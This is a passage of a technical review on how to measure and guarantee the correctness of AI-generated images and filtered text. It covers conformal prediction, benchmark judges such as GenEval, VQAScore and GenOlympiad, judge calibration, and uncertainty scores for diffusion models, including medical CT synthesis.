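Image super-resolution models turn a small, coarse picture into a large, sharp one by inventing the missing detail. Their outputs are unusually easy to check for generated images, because a developer can shrink a sharp photograph, have the model enlarge it and compare the result with the original.

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, use such comparisons to mark the pixels that a viewer can trust. The model enlarges the same picture several times, and the method computes how much each part varies between versions. The trusted region consists of all pixels whose variation is at most $t$. For each of $n$ test photographs, the developer finds $L_i(t)$, the largest error anywhere in the trusted region, on a scale from 0 to 3. The method then uses the largest $t$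 for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 3\right) \le \alpha.$$

The added 3 allows for the worst possible error on the new picture, so the expected largest error in that picture's trusted region is at most $\alpha$. With 29 photographs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the added 3 alone reaches the limit ($3/30 = 0.1$), so the method needs many more photographs.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on how the developer measures error. Comparing colours pixel by pixel gives a bound on colour differences. Adame and colleagues also had people mark where the enlarged image visibly differed from the original, and assigned an error of 1 to marked pixels and 0 to the rest. The largest error in the trusted region is then 1 if the region contains any marked pixel and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the region contains a visible difference. With $\alpha = 0.187$, at most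 18.7 percent of pictures should have a visible difference anywhere in the trusted region. This is a guarantee of correctness for part of an image, but in the published examples the method excluded large areas to achieve it.

Blurring both images before comparing their colours made the trusted regions larger at the same $\alpha$, which the paper describes as an improvement. But part of the gain comes from a looser standard, because blurring hides small mistakes.

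The test photographs must also be new to the model, which is hard to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet. If only $n_{\text{new}}$ of the $n$ photographs are new, the bound rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(n+1)/(n_{\text{new}}+1)$. For example, if 50 of 99 photographs were in the training data, the bound doubles to $2\alpha$.

An image generated from a text description has no original to compare it with. In *Conformal Reliability*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to evaluate the models that generate such images. They estimate a region that contains, say, 90 percent of a model's likely outputs for a prompt and report the worst score in that region on a chosen similarity measure. Developers can use this score to compare models, but it doesn't guarantee that any single image is correct.

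### Meeting the target by saying nothing

An empty text contains no false claims, so claim removal counts it as correct. Suppose a method returns an empty text for 60 percent of prompts, and 75 percent of its other texts are free of errors. Its success rate is $0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.90$, which meets a 90 percent guarantee, but a reader who gets a non-empty text has only a 75 percent chance that it is free of errors.

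*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of outputs that aren't empty and the success rate among those outputs alone. It also measures whether the text left after filtering contains enough correct information to answer the question. The models received a reference text with each prompt, which should make it easier to answer correctly. Even so, at high factuality targets, conformal filtering deleted many true claims and often left texts that were empty or useless.

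Larger scoring models did not reliably help. At a 95 percent target, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as one with 32 billion. Small models trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim matched or outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

Any errors in the labels also carry over to the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto note that the guarantee holds for any judge, including an automatic fact-checker, but it covers only whether that judge would accept the text.

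### Changing a setting on the same model

Several tests from 2026 measure what happens when new cases differ from the labelled ones. In the simplest, reported in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model fixed and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision at which the model runs, which operators often lower to save memory. They tested eight small models with 12 combinations of these settings.

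The table shows how often the returned set contained the correct option, averaged over the models. The target was 0.90. The models ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, and the threshold came either from those same settings or from one of the other 11 combinations of settings.

| Dataset | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
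| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

Changing the temperature can cause this. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, and the second option is correct. Its score is $1 - 0.3 = 0.70$, so a threshold of 0.75 includes it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces its probability to 0.24 and raises its score to 0.76, so the same threshold excludes it.

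The shortfall varied widely between datasets and models. On a fourth dataset, the average was within a few points of the target. With low precision and results averaged over all four temperatures, the worst threshold for DBpedia-14 gave a success rate of 0.89 for one model and 0.22 for another. Computing a threshold for every combination of settings and using the highest restored the target almost everywhere, but made the sets larger. Pooling the labelled cases from all the settings did not restore the target, and reached only 0.686 on MMLU-Pro.

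These tests covered only tasks with a fixed list of options. The same problem should affect free-form text, because temperature also changes how often sampled answers agree. An operator who controls the settings can avoid the problem by recalculating the threshold each time they change.

### New models and new kinds of error

Chen and colleagues tested claim removal on texts written by Qwen3-4B, using two sets of 50 labelled examples. GPT-4 had written one set, which Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, and Qwen3-4B wrote the other. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of fully correct texts could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest on maths problems. With some scores, the method still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and these scores worked less well with other models.

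In a harsher test, the researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the success rate fell sharply. The test exaggerates the ordinary risk, because the researchers kept only false claims that a language model classified as something it might have written. But it shows that the guarantee doesn't protect against a new kind of error that the score can't detect.

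The success rate returned to the target when the developer also added enough false claims to the labelled examples. When false replacements made up 25 percent of the claims in the new texts but only 10 percent in the labelled examples, the rate stayed far below the target. When they made up 25 percent in both, the method met the target but returned an empty text much more often.

Another approach gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meanings of the prompts. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it reports success rates closer to the target than those of standard conformal prediction when the subject changes. Comparing prompts doesn't help when the model changes, since a new model can make different errors on the same questions.

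## What it means for an image to be correct

For an image, "correct" can mean at least four different things, and the same image can have a high probability of being correct in one sense and almost none in another. A developer who guarantees that 90 percent of a system's images will pass a test therefore still has to choose the test.

### Four different events

Most people who use an image generator want the image to match their prompt. Someone who needs a map or an anatomical drawing also wants it to show the real thing accurately, and the two aims can conflict. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A real needle points north and the sun sets roughly in the west, so an image that matches the prompt shows a compass pointing the wrong way.

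A third event is that the image agrees with a reference image. This works for enlarging a photograph, where an original exists. It is too strict for most prompts, because two good pictures of the same scene can differ in every pixel. A reference is still useful if the image only has to agree with it on stated points, such as the number of atoms in a molecule.

Finally, a correct image can mean one that looks plausible. A realistic photograph of four apples is plausible but wrong if the prompt asked for three. In GenOlympiad, the language model GPT-6 Astra drew pictures by writing code and fully satisfied 40.5 percent of the scored prompts, compared with 14.9 percent for the image generator GPT-Image-2.5. Yet a model judge rated GPT-Image-2.5's pictures as more attractive, at 5.51 out of 10 against 4.61. Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of realism, can't be used to label single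 images because it compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones.

### One prompt, six checks

Researchers most often test whether an image matches its prompt. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts into "atoms", which are objects, attributes (including numbers) and relations. The prompt "three red apples to the left of a blue cup" has six atoms, and each leaves some detail unspecified.

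| Atom | Check | What the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| apples | Does the image show apples? | Whether a half-hidden apple counts |
| three | Are there exactly three? | Whether a fourth, green apple may lie elsewhere |
| red | Are the apples red? | How much yellow a red apple may have |
| cup | Does the image show a cup? | Whether a mug is a cup |
| blue | Is the cup blue? | Whether a blue pattern on white is enough |
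| to the left of | Are the apples left of the cup? | Whether an apple may overlap the cup |

The checks must also connect each property to its object. An image of three blue apples beside a red cup contains every colour and object in the prompt, but the colours are on the wrong objects. The prompt doesn't specify the table, the light or the style, so any choice there is acceptable. A correctness rule has to settle the open points listed in the table and specify whether an image that passes five of the six checks is wrong or five sixths right.

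### Checking with an object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) automated such checks for short prompts built from templates. An object detector outlines each object and gives it a confidence score. GenEval accepts objects that score above 0.3, but raises the threshold to 0.9 when checking the number of objects, because the detector otherwise finds too many. To check an object's colour, it paints the background grey and uses a second model, CLIP, to choose among colour names. To check position, it compares the centres of the objects' outlines. It counts an image as correct only if the image passes every check for its prompt.

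On 1,200 images in 2023, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83 percent of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91 percent of the time. Objects with holes, overlapping objects and clip art caused some of the errors.

These figures no longer apply to current generators. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 new human annotations and found that GenEval's scores were within about 3 percentage points of human scores for two older generators. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, however, GenEval marked 75.4 percent of images as correct, while people accepted 93.1 percent. GenEval therefore wrongly rejected at least 17.7 percent of the images, or about 72 percent of the 24.6 percent it rejected in total. Its object detector was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables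 from above with chairs or people around them, so it could miss a table drawn differently. A probability fitted to GenEval's labels would have become much too low as generators improved, even if it had been perfectly calibrated in 2023.

### The probability of "yes"

*TIFA* (2023) replaced the detector with questions. A language model turns the prompt into questions, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text as input) answers them from the image, and the score is the share of right answers. VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced, uses a single question. For the apples, it would be: "Does this figure show 'three red apples to the left of a blue cup'? Please answer yes or no." The score is

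$$\text{VQAScore} = \hat{p}(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}).$$

This score is the probability that a model will write the word "Yes", just as the "True" probability for a text answer is the probability of writing a particular option. It resembles a probability of correctness because it lies between 0 and 1 and the question describes the right event, but it depends on the model's tendency to answer "Yes" as well as on the image. Lin and colleagues found that one model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "yes" to 80 percent of a set of questions whose right answer was "no". A model with this tendency can give nearly every image a high score and still rank good images above bad ones.

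The early evidence for VQAScore concerned ranking. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.85 on three sets of generated images. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), its correlation with human ratings was 0.50, the highest of ten automatic scores. The correlation was 0.16 for CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the text. However, *Who Evaluates the Evaluations* (Saxon and colleagues, 2024) found that TIFA and similar model-based checks did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a difficult set of errors made by image generators. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles and colleagues, 2025) found that a score's performance could vary with the evaluation setting.

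To show that VQAScore is calibrated, a researcher would have to compare its scores with people's verdicts on images from one generator and one kind of prompt. Fitting the scores to those verdicts could correct them, but the researcher would have to test the fit again for each new generator.

### Good ranking at the wrong level

Kamath and colleagues come close to such a test. Their benchmark has 800 prompts with three to ten atoms each. For half of the prompts, people marked which atoms were right in images from eight generators. The automatic score, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model to answer one question per atom and records the probability the model gives to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are correct, and the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole image is correct. The table compares both means with the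 human results, in percent.

| Generator | Atoms correct, people | Arithmetic mean | Images fully correct, people | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

For the three newer generators, the average score per atom is within 2 points of the figure from human judgments. Calibration requires these averages to be close, but close averages don't prove calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

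The scores for whole images are 6 to 14 points too high for these generators, even though the geometric mean ranks images very well, with an AUROC of 0.945. Part of the overestimate comes from using a geometric mean. Six atoms with a probability of 0.9 each have a geometric mean of 0.9, but the chance that all six are right is only 0.53 if errors are independent. Whether or not errors are independent, a geometric mean of calibrated probabilities can't be too low, because it is never below the lowest of them, and the chance that all the atoms are right is never above the lowest (the upper Fréchet bound).

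Soft-TIFA's ranking was better than VQAScore's, which had an AUROC of 0.924 with the same vision-language model. Lin and colleagues had instead found that a single question worked better than splitting the prompt. For a prompt about someone who talks angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, one automatic splitter had asked "is the someone talking angrily?" Kamath and colleagues avoid such nonsense by generating the questions from the same templates as the prompts. Their result is good evidence for splitting simple prompts, but users' prompts have no templates from which to generate questions.

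The choice of judge matters too. VQAScore ranked images less well when the generator was newer than the vision-language model judging them. Soft-TIFA's rankings worsened less, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer when the kind of image is unfamiliar.

### Marking images like exam papers

Two recent benchmarks use much harder prompts, with a separate marking scheme for each prompt. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) contains 1,000 drawing tasks from ten subjects, including chemistry, music and history. Each task has a reference image and an average of 6.9 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. GPT-5 acts as the judge and receives both the reference image and the generated one. It also grades spelling, logical consistency and readability from 0 to 2, so GenExam combines agreement with the prompt,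 factual accuracy and some aspects of plausibility.

Under the strict score, an image is correct only if it passes every question and gets full marks on the other three grades. The relaxed score gives partial credit:

$$\text{relaxed} = 0.7\,C + 0.1\,(S + L + R),$$

where $C$ is the weighted share of questions passed and $S$, $L$ and $R$ are the three grades, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, had a strict score of 70.2 percent and a relaxed score of 93.0. An average of 93 percent of the marks is therefore compatible with three in ten images containing an error.

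Five experts graded 250 images from an older generator, GPT-Image-1. The relaxed score correlated at 0.84 with their overall ratings, compared with 0.18 for the single-question VQAScore, so one question seems inadequate for technical drawings. The judge's value for $C$ differed from the experts' by 0.10 on average. With about seven questions per image, each question contributes about 0.14 to $C$, so a typical difference is close to one question, which is enough to change a strict verdict. The sample also provides little evidence about fully correct images. GPT-Image-1's strict score was only 13.1 percent, so a typical sample of 250 would contain about 33 images that passed.

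### Drawing on the image to check it

GenOlympiad, from October 2026, has 801 prompts that Hu and colleagues chose because leading generators often fail them. One asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. A program first checks easy questions, such as whether the image shows many dice, and gives a score of zero if any of them fails. It then checks the hard questions. The strict score requires all the hard questions to pass, while the relaxed score adds up the weights of those that do. Nano Banana Pro, the best dedicated image generator, scored 23.9 on the strict measure and 40.0 on the relaxed one.

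Vision-language models often count badly, so Hu and colleagues use a method they call grounding for 557 of the tasks. For the dice, the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) draws a box around each die, checks whether the box fits, and repeats the step if it doesn't. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For the compass, the program tests whether a line drawn through the needle meets the outline of the sun.

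Hu and colleagues compared the results with the majority answers of three people per question, on images from five generators.

| Questions | Number | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 365 | 95.3% |
| Easy | 131 | 94.7% |
| Hard | 234 | 95.7% |
| Hard, needing grounding, but judged without it | 117 | 68.4% |
| The same questions, judged with grounding | 117 | 91.5% |

The large gain from grounding comes from changing how the judge examines the image rather than from using a better model. A judge without grounding can do much worse than the 95.3 percent. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered yes-or-no questions about generated images one at a time. Its average accuracy was 70.6 percent, with equal weight given to questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no".

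Hu and colleagues also report that people agreed with the program in 174 of the 178 cases where it passed a question and in 174 of the 187 where it failed one. For questions like these, a "pass" therefore means a 98 percent probability of being correct, and a "fail" means a 7 percent probability. But these probabilities depend on how often the generator is right, and people accepted about half of the answers in this sample. If a generator got only 10 percent of such questions right and the program's error rates stayed the same, a "pass" would be correct only about 82 percent of the time.

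Agreement between different judges is weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 gave the same result on 96.7 percent of the questions and disagreed on about 12. Gemini differed from people on 17 questions, so GPT-5.6 must have made the same error on at least five of them.

GenOlympiad excludes a task if grounding keeps failing, for instance because objects are too small or overlap. This avoids unreliable labels but narrows the reference class to images on which grounding succeeds. Weaker generators had more tasks excluded, so their scores cover a more selective set of images. A probability fitted to the remaining images would not apply to an image on which grounding fails.

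### How errors add up over six questions

The apple prompt takes six questions. At 95 percent agreement per question, if the judge's errors are independent, the chance that all six answers are right is $0.95^6 = 0.735$, so the judge makes at least one mistake on 26 percent of images. At 91.5 percent agreement, all six answers are right for 59 percent of images, and at 68.4 percent, for only 10 percent. If the errors aren't independent, a 5 percent error rate per question can affect anywhere from 5 to 30 percent of images.

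Strict scoring turns most of these mistakes into wrong rejections. A fully correct image passes only if the judge answers "yes" to all six questions, so the judge rejects 26 percent of such images. An image with one fault passes only if the judge misses the fault and answers the other five questions correctly, which has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.95^5 = 0.039$. Suppose half of a generator's images are fully correct and the other half have one fault each. The strict score would then be 39 percent instead of 50. An image that passed would have a 95 percent chance of being correct, and one that failed would still have a 22 percent chance.

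The generator's own errors compound in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4 percent of atoms right in GenEval 2. If each atom independently had that chance of being right, about 36 percent of the images would be fully correct, close to the 31 percent that people judged fully correct.

### Calibration tests of image judges

Few studies have tested whether an image judge's confidence is calibrated. The most thorough from 2025 and 2026 is Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues' *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025). They showed GPT-4o pairs of images generated from the same prompt, asked which image was better, and compared its choices and confidence with human preferences in 14,400 pairs.

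The wording of the question made a large difference, so Slyman and colleagues asked each question in several ways and combined the probabilities. Their method groups images by visual similarity and uses a few labelled pairs to learn how much weight to give each wording in each group. The table shows results with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
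| One random wording | 0.667 | 0.260 | 0.271 |
| The wording with the best accuracy on the labelled pairs | 0.812 | 0.127 | 0.152 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.804 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Weights that depend on the kind of image | 0.820 | 0.091 | 0.135 |

With one random wording, the Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 percent would get. The plain average uses no labels and achieves most of the improvement, so anyone who uses a model judge has good reason to word the question in more than one way. The remaining error of 0.09 is substantial. The test also predicts which of two images people prefer. People can prefer one of two images that both show four apples, so a calibrated 90 percent in this test isn't a 90 percent chance that an image matches its prompt.

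Yes-or-no questions are closer to that event. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) computes a confidence for them by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which removes the effect of other possible first words. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) forced Qwen3-VL-8B to answer 13,077 questions about a dialogue between two people with different maps. When the model saw both maps, its calibration error was 0.174 overall, 0.094 where the right answer was "yes", and 0.403 where it was "no".

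The last two figures suggest a bias towards "yes", but they exaggerate the miscalibration. Sorting questions by their right answer puts every wrong "yes" in the same group, so even a calibrated judge would look overconfident in that group, as with the selected questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The overall figure of 0.174 is the better measure, but it comes from maps and dialogue, so it may not hold for generated pictures.

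Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, compared fitted scores with human ratings of how well long descriptions matched photographs. They fitted a Platt-style curve to matched and mismatched pairs, without using the human ratings. The resulting scores still correlated highly with the ratings. Some versions that first transformed the models' representations of images and text had a better slope and intercept but a weaker correlation. The test covered only 25 pairs, each with about 51 ratings, and its target was the average rating rather than the probability that a description matches.

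## Uncertainty scores for generated images

Besides using a judge model to examine a finished picture, researchers have tried to get a confidence score from the image generator itself, mostly by measuring how much its output varies. This is similar to checking whether a language model's repeated answers agree, but agreement is harder to determine between two pictures than between two short answers.

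### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $a_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until the image is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image, the value of $t$ and usually a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of perhaps 50 steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Starting from different random noise produces a different picture.

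A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but a diffusion network outputs only a correction to the current image, so it provides no step probabilities to multiply. Extra calculations can yield a likelihood for some diffusion models, but it would help little here.

### Why the probability of the pixels wouldn't help

Some other generators provide probabilities because they produce an image as a sequence of tokens. As with text, the product of the token probabilities is the chance of producing exactly that output. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied one such generator in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* and found that images whose tokens had higher entropy tended to get lower scores from automatic quality measures. Entropy may therefore help rank images, but as with text, it isn't a probability of being correct.

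*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) uses a zebra to explain the difficulty. Swapping its black and white stripes changes many pixels but leaves the meaning of the picture intact. Suppose the striped coat covers 4,000 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. Swapping the stripes changes each of those pixels by 1, so the squared distance from the original is 4,000. Adding a fifth leg that covers 200 pixels gives a squared distance of at most 200. By this measure, the five-legged zebra is at least twenty times closer to the original than the one with swapped stripes, which is just as good as the original.

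### Comparing pictures with pictures

The simplest score measures the difference between two images generated from the same prompt. Franchi and colleagues tested this along with two methods that start from a single generated image. One adds noise to the image and has the model restore it, and the other hides parts of the image and has the model fill them in. If the model has learned the subject well, the result should be close to the original image.

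All three methods need to measure the difference between images. Franchi and colleagues used the squared pixel difference and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the images. Both measures also include differences in things the prompt didn't specify. For example, two images of a zebra by a river can differ in the light, the pose and the far bank, and still both match the prompt.

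### Describing the picture in words

PUNC, the method that Franchi and colleagues propose, uses a vision-language model to caption the generated image, then compares the caption with the prompt. Suppose the prompt mentions a zebra and a river, and the caption mentions a zebra, grass and a sunset. Recall is the share of the prompt's content that appears in the caption, here one half. Precision is the share of the caption's content that appears in the prompt, here one third.

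Franchi and colleagues use low recall as a sign that the model doesn't know something in the prompt, and low precision as a sign that the prompt left much unspecified. They estimate recall and precision from overlapping words or from the similarity of word representations.

They tested four image generators on 20,000 detailed prompts describing ordinary photographs, and on several sets of unusual prompts. The AUROC in the table is the chance that an unusual prompt gets a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one, averaged over the generators. (The restoring and filling-in methods don't work with one of the four, which makes an image in a single step.)

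| Unusual prompts | Two images, pixel difference | Best restoring or filling-in score | PUNC, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Textures | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Vague prompts | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

PUNC did very well on microscope images and much worse on textures. Franchi and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because the generators were trained on textures. On misspelled prompts, word overlap ranked the prompts the wrong way round. Comparing word representations instead raised the AUROC to 0.74.

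The score's perfect result on vague prompts may simply reflect how short those prompts were. Each consisted of "An image of" followed by the name of an object. If the prompt has five words and the caption has 40, at most an eighth of the caption can match the prompt, however good the image is.

The labels in this test describe the prompt, not the image. Even if a generator produced a good microscope image of a cell, the test would still count high uncertainty as the right result. The figures therefore measure how well PUNC detects unusual prompts. They don't measure its calibration or how well it ranks correct images above incorrect ones.

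### Changing the model slightly

Another family of scores measures how the image changes when the network's weights change. Finite training data leave some doubt about what the weights should be, and Bayesian methods represent this doubt as a probability distribution over weights. If many plausible sets of weights produce the same image, the training data presumably determined what it should look like.

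In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) approximate the distribution of the weights in a trained network's last layer by a bell curve around their trained values. They draw five sets of weights from it and use each set to generate another image from the same starting noise. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of a distribution fitted to those numbers.

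Using CLIP instead of pixels matters. Jazbec and colleagues found that BayesDiff, an earlier method that treats the last layer similarly but computes uncertainty from pixels, gave its highest uncertainty mostly to pictures with cluttered backgrounds. Their own score had the same fault when they computed it from pixels.

They generated 12,000 images of everyday objects and animals and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The table shows the results for one of their two generators. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the whole collection differs from real photographs, so lower is better. "Realistic" is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and "coverage" is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

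| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID | Realistic (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Jazbec and colleagues' score | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Similarity to real photographs | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

The score identifies some poor images, but about 45 percent of the 2,000 discarded images were also realistic, if 60.9 percent of all 12,000 images were realistic and 64.1 percent of those kept were. The filter also removed some variety, partly because certain kinds of object had higher uncertainty than others. A score based on similarity to real photographs found more realistic images, although combining it with the uncertainty score lowered the FID further, to 7.60.

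Making five extra images takes 250 runs of the network beyond the 50 for the original image. With the other generator, a single extra image made in 25 steps kept most of the benefit, with an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for a random choice.

In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) avoid most of this computation by training the network to predict the variance of its own corrections. They use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. On 256×256-pixel images, the predicted uncertainty of small patches had a rank correlation of 0.54 with their distance from real image patches, compared with 0.18 for BayesDiff. A method that adds small disturbances during generation had a correlation of −0.47, so patches it scored as more uncertain tended to be closer to real ones.

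These tests all assess realism, by measuring either how well the scores rank images or the effect of removing the worst-ranked ones. None of them measures calibration or how well an image matches its prompt.

### Scans with a right answer

Medical scans allow a stricter test, because the patient has only one anatomy. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) studies a diffusion model that turns an ordinary abdominal CT scan into one that looks as if the patient had received a contrast agent. These agents make blood vessels stand out, but doctors may withhold them from patients with poor kidney function. The researchers had real contrast scans of the same patients for comparison.

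Along with each synthetic scan, the model outlines the lumen, the channel inside the aorta through which blood flows. Ou and colleagues measured correctness by comparing this outline with the true one, using the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pixels inside the two outlines. If each contains 100 pixels and they share 90, Dice is 0.9. The model's average Dice score was about 0.90.

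An outline could be wrong even if the synthetic scan is right. To check for this, Ou and colleagues had three separately trained networks outline the lumen in the synthetic scans. The networks' outlines agreed with the model's outlines at an average Dice of 0.95. That supports using the outline to judge the scan, though the disagreement of 0.05 is half the average error of 0.10.

The main test used 1,316 slices from 20 patients. Ou and colleagues compared six ways of producing variation:

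- **Repeated sampling** starts from 400 different patches of noise.
- **Changed inputs** rotate, resize or crop the original scan slightly.
- **Dropout** randomly switches off parts of the network during generation.
- **An ensemble** uses four separately trained models.
- **HyperDiff** trains a second network to generate plausible weights for the first.
- **BayesDiff** treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

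For each method, a pixel's uncertainty is the variance of its brightness. The table shows how well this variance ranked incorrect pixels above correct ones within the aorta, and how closely the average uncertainty of small regions followed their error rates.

| Method | AUROC for pixels | Rank correlation for regions |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.830 | 0.65 |
| HyperDiff | 0.815 | 0.64 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.809 | 0.60 |
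| Changed inputs | 0.787 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 0.689 | 0.44 |
| BayesDiff | 0.493 | −0.24 |

The uncertainty scores from five of the six methods are informative about anatomical errors. Some of this information may be obvious, since both errors and variation are likely to be greatest at the edge of the lumen. The sixth method, BayesDiff, was no better than chance at identifying errors pixel by pixel, and the regions it scored as most uncertain tended to contain fewer errors. Ou and colleagues think this is because it varies only one layer. It was also the fastest method, taking 0.22 seconds per test case compared with 42 to 55 seconds for the others.

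For whole slices, the AUROC depended on the Dice threshold used to define a failure. With failure defined as a Dice below 0.65, dropout, changed inputs, repeated sampling and the ensemble all had an AUROC above 0.9. Their AUROC stayed above 0.8 up to a threshold of about 0.85, but kept falling as the threshold rose to 0.9. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a strict threshold classes some slices as failures and nearly identical ones as successes.

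Discarding the most uncertain slices leads to the same conclusion. HyperDiff did best here, but its average Dice improved by only about 0.03, to about 0.93, after the researchers removed 95 percent of the slices (about 1,250 of 1,316). A hospital could use such a score to catch badly wrong scans, but low uncertainty would be a poor reason to trust a scan where a small error matters.

### Scans from other hospitals

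Ou and colleagues repeated the test on 5,950 slices from 61 patients in Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. Dropout was the most consistent method, with an AUROC above 0.8 for nearly all definitions of failure and most ways of turning a map of uncertain pixels into one number. BayesDiff was again the weakest at most thresholds. The reference outlines are less reliable here, because a network drew them and people only reviewed them.

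About a quarter of these slices, from 18 patients, showed stents (metal tubes that hold a blood vessel open). None of the training scans contained stents. All methods except BayesDiff ranked slices with stents as more uncertain than the others, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, although the most uncertain pixels weren't always on the stent.

Both tests contain less independent data than the number of slices suggests, because neighbouring slices of the same patient show almost the same anatomy. Like the earlier studies, this one tests ranking and detection, not calibration, and variance in brightness has no fixed relation to the chance that a scan is wrong.

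### Videos with many acceptable versions

In *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art* (Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave a video generator written descriptions of 250 artworks, but not the artworks themselves, and had it make four short videos from each description. They converted the 1,000 videos into lists of numbers, much as Jazbec and colleagues did with images, and measured how far apart the four videos of each artwork were.

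This variation reflected differences in interpretation. A vision-language model compared the versions' subject, setting, mood, style and other features, and its assessment of how much they differed had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured variation. The counts in this table show that the variation did not indicate whether the videos resembled the original artwork.

| Variation between the four videos | Close to the original | Not close to the original | Share close |
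|---|---|---|---|
| High | 97 | 56 | 63% |
| Low | 60 | 37 | 62% |

Discarding every description with high variation would remove 97 sets that came close to the artwork and keep 37 that didn't, and it would hardly change the share of close sets.

Distance from the original isn't necessarily a fault, either. The generator received only the description, and a video can match the description well without looking like the painting described.

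A single measure of variation also doesn't show the pattern of differences among the videos. Three similar videos and one outlier can have the same average distance between videos as two matching pairs. An editor might drop the outlier in the first case and offer a choice between two interpretations in the second. On artificial sets with known patterns, Roy and colleagues' method identified the pattern with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But on the real videos, adding information about the pattern didn't improve predictions of how much the interpretations differed.

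### When variation means error

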